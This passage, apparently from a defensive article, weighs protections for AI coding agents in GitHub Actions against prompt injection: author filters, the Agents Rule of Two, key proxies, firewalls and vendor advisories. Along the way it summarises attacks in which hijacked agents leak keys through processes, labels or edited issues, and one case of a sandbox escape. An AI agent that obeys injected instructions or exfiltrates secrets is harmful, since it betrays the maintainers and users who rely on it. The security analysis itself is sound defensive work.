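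Vendors are better placed than maintainers to apply this defence, because the list of such files can change with each new version of an agent.

The defence experiment also left out issues, because the defences it tested apply only to pull requests. This gap matters because the theft of Cline's publishing token probably began with an issue. There, Claude needed the shell to install the attacker's package, so restricting its tools should have blocked the known route. An agent that only sorts issues loses little without a shell.

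### Refusing strangers and approving runs

Refusing outside authors stopped all nine attacks, but only because every attack came from someone not on the list of trusted authors, which the researchers describe as a property of their set of attacks. The agent would still load a malicious configuration file that was already in the project when the maintainers introduced the filter.

The filter prevented one ordinary task in the experiment, but it would probably disrupt more work in a project that depends on volunteers, because none of its outside contributors would get an automatic review. It would hardly affect a small company whose employees write nearly all of its code.

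An author filter checks who wrote the text, while the usual caller check covers only who started the agent. Both matter when a maintainer calls an agent into a public discussion. Anthropic's *Security* page for Claude Code Action describes a setting that passes on only comments from named users. The action also strips HTML comments, invisible characters and other hidden text before the content reaches Claude. This would remove instructions like those Microsoft found in an HTML comment, but not visible ones, such as the pull request title in Guan's attack. Anthropic expects people to find new ways of hiding text and advises maintainers to read the raw content first.

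Requiring a maintainer to approve each run blocks every attack until the maintainer approves, because the agent doesn't start before then. Approval neither restricts the agent once it runs nor removes malicious content from the contribution. The protection therefore depends on how carefully someone reads the contribution before approving it, which is part of the work the agent was supposed to save.

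GitHub's built-in approval also works poorly for agents with stored keys, because the fork runs that need approval don't receive those keys. In practice, a maintainer who wants to approve each use of such an agent has to start it with a comment or a label. OpenAI's *Security* page for Codex Action warns that starting the agent by labelling a stranger's issue still leaves the risk of prompt injection. Attackers can hide instructions in commit messages, which reviewers often skip, and in screenshots.

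The text can also change after approval. CodeAnt AI's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* describes a flaw in the cutoff that Claude Code Action uses to exclude anything written after a maintainer starts a run. The attacker had to be a collaborator, but GitHub's triage role, which allows managing issues but not changing code, was enough. Someone with that role could move the cutoff later and add text, which the maintainer's run would then use while able to push code. Anthropic rated the flaw 7.5 out of 10 for severity.

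### The Rule of Two

Microsoft's advice for deciding which combinations are safe is the Agents Rule of Two. An AI workflow may have any two of these capabilities, but never all three:

- It processes untrusted input, such as issues and pull requests.
- It can reach secrets or sensitive systems through its tools.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world through its tools.

This is close to Willison's lethal trifecta, but it also covers changes that don't leak data, such as the moved release label in GitInject's test-log attack.

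An author filter removes untrusted input, and restricting tools and permissions can remove the agent's ability to change things or communicate. Secrets are harder to remove because an agent that uses a commercial model needs a provider key. An agent that answers strangers' issues therefore breaks the rule if its tools can reach that key. To comply, the maintainer has to keep strangers' issues away from the agent, stop it from replying, or move the key somewhere it can't read.

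A maintainer who applies the rule to one workflow at a time can miss an attack that crosses into another. If Cline had removed the provider key from its issue-sorting workflow, that workflow would have had untrusted input and a shell but no stored secret, which is roughly what the rule allows. An attacker could still have reached the publishing tokens through the shared cache at the time. The rule therefore has to cover everything one workflow can pass to another, including caches, saved files and the model's answer.

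Microsoft also recommends a stricter system prompt that states the agent's one task and lists the content it must never treat as instructions. Microsoft says this can reduce noise and block simple attacks. Unlike the other measures, the prompt works only if the model obeys it.

### Separating reading from writing

GitHub built its Agentic Workflows around the assumption that an attacker may take control of the agent. Maintainers describe a task, and a compiler turns the description into an ordinary GitHub Actions workflow with fixed limits. GitHub gives four design principles: use several layers of defence, don't trust agents with secrets, check all writes before applying them, and log everything.

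Suppose a project uses such a workflow to sort new issues. According to GitHub's description of the architecture, the workflow checks the caller's role and sanitises the text before the agent starts. The agent then runs in isolation with read-only GitHub tools. It can propose a label or a comment, which the workflow saves without applying. After a security check, a separate job with limited write permissions applies the proposal if it is a kind of change that the maintainers declared in advance.

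In the PromptPwnd attack on Google's issue-sorting agent, Gemini used its own editing tool to replace an issue's text with credentials. Declaring a fixed set of labels as the only permitted output would have blocked the attack, because the writing job could not have published the credentials.

The separation fails if the writing job accepts anything the agent produces, as the second job in OpenAI's sample review workflow does. OpenAI lets maintainers require the agent's answer to follow a set structure, which leaves little room for a key if it permits only a few labels, but plenty if it includes a free-text field.

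The two jobs also need separate machines. OpenAI advises running Codex as the last step of its job because a hijacked agent could leave a program running, overwrite the code of an action that runs later, or plant a script for Git to execute. A new job on a GitHub-hosted runner starts on a fresh machine, which avoids these risks unless the job restores files that the agent could have altered.

GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes a detection job that runs between the two jobs and checks the agent's output and code changes for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code. Maintainers can choose whether a finding blocks the change or sends it for review. This may catch careless attacks, but it might miss a disguised key, as GitHub's secret scanner did in Microsoft's test. Keeping keys away from the agent is safer.

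### Keeping the provider key outside the sandbox

An agent can use a model without holding the model provider's key. In GitHub's design, the agent sends its requests to a proxy, a separate program that holds the key and forwards the requests to the provider. ByteByteGo's *The Security Architecture of GitHub Agentic Workflow* explains that model keys and GitHub tokens go only into the containers that need them, and never into the agent's container.

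Microsoft's attack on Claude Code Action, the GEMINI.md attack and Guan's attack on Anthropic's security reviewer all took the key from a process that the agent could inspect. Keeping the key in a separate container should block these methods.

This protection assumes that the agent can't escape its container. Worty and Madder escaped Codex's sandbox in their own test environment and then recovered tokens from elsewhere on the runner. A proxy on the same physical or virtual machine could be exposed to an attacker who escapes in the same way.

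A hijacked agent can also keep using the proxy while its job runs. The attacker can't steal the key for later use, but they can still waste the owner's money. GitHub lets maintainers limit the loss by setting a budget for each run.

OpenAI protects the key differently in Codex Action. According to the *codex-action* documentation, the default setting, `drop-sudo`, stops Codex from acting as the machine's administrator. Maintainers can also run Codex under a separate account with few privileges. These protections are needed because programs on GitHub's own runners can normally become administrator without a password, and an administrator can read information about other processes as if it were ordinary files. An agent could read the key this way and include it in its answer. OpenAI says many developers are surprised that this can happen even when the agent has read-only file access and no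 network.

Removing administrator rights does not protect a token that the checkout step saved in an ordinary file, so a project also needs the `persist-credentials: false` setting.

### Limiting traffic and shortening credentials

A firewall can restrict the agent to approved destinations. It would have stopped RyotaK's leak, which passed an address on the attacker's server to a permitted GitHub command. It would also have stopped the leak through the Hugging Face download counter, unless the project had approved that site. The exception for Hugging Face was built into Claude Code's own web tool, so a firewall outside the agent would not have included it.

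The main drawback of a firewall is maintenance. The agent may need package registries or online documentation, and someone has to decide whether each new site is safe. The list of allowed sites also has to include GitHub, so a firewall is of little use unless the project also limits what the agent can publish.

Short-lived credentials reduce the harm after a theft. Anthropic tells maintainers who admit strangers to use the job's GITHUB_TOKEN instead of a personal access token. A personal token stays the same between runs, so an attacker might recover it a little at a time. If an agent could leak only eight bits per run through its choice of labels, each run would reveal eight bits of a different GITHUB_TOKEN, and the attacker could never assemble a whole one. Claude Code Action can also limit how many times Claude calls a particular script in one run, which slows this kind of leak.

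Provider keys need extra protection because they usually stay the same for months. Microsoft recommends a separate key for each workflow and environment, with alerts for unfamiliar network addresses or sudden increases in use. A project can then revoke one stolen key without interrupting its other workflows.

A publishing credential that expired after an hour would probably have prevented Cline's unauthorised release, which came two weeks after the last suspicious failure in its release job. An attacker who acted during the job could still have published something. Short lifetimes help less if an outside service will exchange the credential for a more powerful one, as Anthropic's server did in RyotaK's attack, so every credential in that exchange also needs narrow permissions.

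### What each product leaves to the maintainer

The four products in the table have different defaults. A maintainer can weaken any of these defaults, and each product depends on the maintainer to do something it does not do automatically.

| Product | Who can start the agent by default | How it protects the provider key | What the maintainer still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Action | People with write access | If strangers are admitted, it tries to remove secrets from the environment of Claude's commands | Keep strangers' code out of the main working folder |
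| Codex Action | People with write access | It removes Codex's administrator rights | Run Codex last in its job and treat AGENTS.md from a pull request as untrusted |
| Gemini CLI Action | Anyone the workflow's own rules admit | Gemini CLI removes the key from the environment of the commands it starts | Restrict the tools before declaring a folder trusted |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | People who pass a role check, but not through a pull request from a fork | A proxy holds it outside the agent's container | Review any custom steps and integrations |

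For workflows that start on `pull_request_target` or `workflow_run`, Anthropic advises checking out the project's own code in the main folder. If Claude needs the contributor's files, the workflow can put them in a subfolder and give Claude access to it. Claude then starts in a folder of trusted files, so the contributor's CLAUDE.md does not replace the project's. Claude may still read the contributor's CLAUDE.md during the review, and the text could influence it.

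Anthropic also publishes Claude Code Base Action, a simpler component that lacks the caller check and doesn't restore project settings. The missing caller check probably helps explain why Wang and colleagues judged a much larger share of its workflows exploitable.

By default, Anthropic's Claude Code Action also keeps Claude's full output out of the public log, but turning on GitHub's debug mode makes the action print it there. Someone trying to find out why a workflow failed could therefore accidentally give an attacker a way to read the workflow's credentials.

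Google's guidance for Gemini CLI Action recommends that a maintainer start each review, and that workflows not process forks automatically. For untrusted content, it suggests giving the agent only a few tools, such as those for listing, reading and searching files. This restriction protects keys only if the file reader can't open the places where Linux exposes them. In the advisory that OSV reproduces, Google tells maintainers to set the same trust variable whether their workflow handles trusted contributions or has been hardened for untrusted ones, so Gemini CLI can't use the variable to check whether a workflow has been hardened.

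GitHub Agentic Workflows has the strongest design of the four, but part of its safety comes from handling fewer pull requests. Its pull request workflows reject forks by default, according to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*. Maintainers can allow named forks or all forks, though GitHub advises caution about allowing all of them. A public project that keeps the default loses automatic review of outside contributions, as it would with an author filter. GitInject's published results do not include Agentic Workflows, so they don't show how it would perform against the nine attacks if a project allowed forks.

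GitHub also says that the default security model does not cover custom steps and integrations. A maintainer who adds a cloud login step, for instance, has to check whether the agent can reach the resulting credentials.

### Who should have warned users?

The vendors say maintainers are partly responsible for these risks. Anthropic labels the setting that admits users without write access "RISKY". When Guan reported the attack on Anthropic's security reviewer, the company replied that the action was not designed to resist prompt injection. *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) quotes Anthropic's revised documentation, which says maintainers should use the action only on trusted pull requests and recommends requiring approval for all outside contributors.

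Vendors have also fixed many flaws quickly. Anthropic repaired the caller check within four days of RyotaK's report, and the file-reading tool within six days of Microsoft's report. But Anthropic's published example workflow for sorting issues used a setting that its own documentation called risky, and RyotaK found that many repositories had inherited the problem. This weakens the argument that maintainers who copied the example had ignored a warning.

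Guan complains about what happened after the fixes. According to his post, reproduced by ThreatCluster, Anthropic paid him $100, Google paid $1,337 and GitHub paid $500. GitHub first closed his report as a known issue that it could not reproduce, then reopened it after he showed from Copilot's code that the company had tried to prevent such thefts. Lyons reported that when Guan published his findings in April 2026, none of the three companies had assigned CVE numbers or issued public advisories for them.

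Guan said he knew that some users were still running vulnerable versions and might never find out. Without a CVE number, vulnerability scanners will not flag an old version, as The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* points out. Users may also see no sign of an attack, because a thief could restore the pull request's original title, close the request and delete the agent's comment, as Lyons notes.

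This particularly affects maintainers who follow the standard advice to pin an action to an exact version. Pinning protects them if an attacker moves a version label to malicious code, as happened with Trivy. But it also stops them from receiving fixes automatically, so they depend on someone telling them to update.

Google and Anthropic have since published advisories for other flaws. On 24 April 2026, nine days after Guan's post, Google issued one for the folder-trust and command-list faults in Gemini CLI, urging users who had pinned a version to upgrade and check their settings. Anthropic's advisory of 10 June on the `.mcp.json` flaw, which has a CVE number, was also addressed to users who had pinned a vulnerable version. These advisories cover flaws credited to other researchers, so they don't address Guan's complaint about his own three findings. OpenAI's security page for Codex Action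 listed no published advisories in June 2026.

One reasonable objection to treating prompt injection like an ordinary software flaw is that an advisory usually names a version that fixes the problem. Anthropic's response to Guan blocked one command but left another that could read the same data, so calling that version fixed would have misled people. Anthropic could still have published an advisory telling users of every version not to run the action on strangers' pull requests. A warning in the documentation reaches people who are setting up a workflow, but probably not those who set one up a year ago.

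A published advisory can come late or leave it unclear which version is safe. Tenable's *TRA-2026-27* dates its report of the `.mcp.json` flaw to 12 February, almost four months before Anthropic's advisory. By then, users who followed a moving version label had already received the fix, while those with a pinned version had to wait for the warning. GitHub Advisory Database lists 1.0.74 as the safe version, but Tenable lists 1.0.78. Maintainers can avoid this uncertainty by moving to 1.0.94 or later, which also includes the fixes for RyotaK's attacks.
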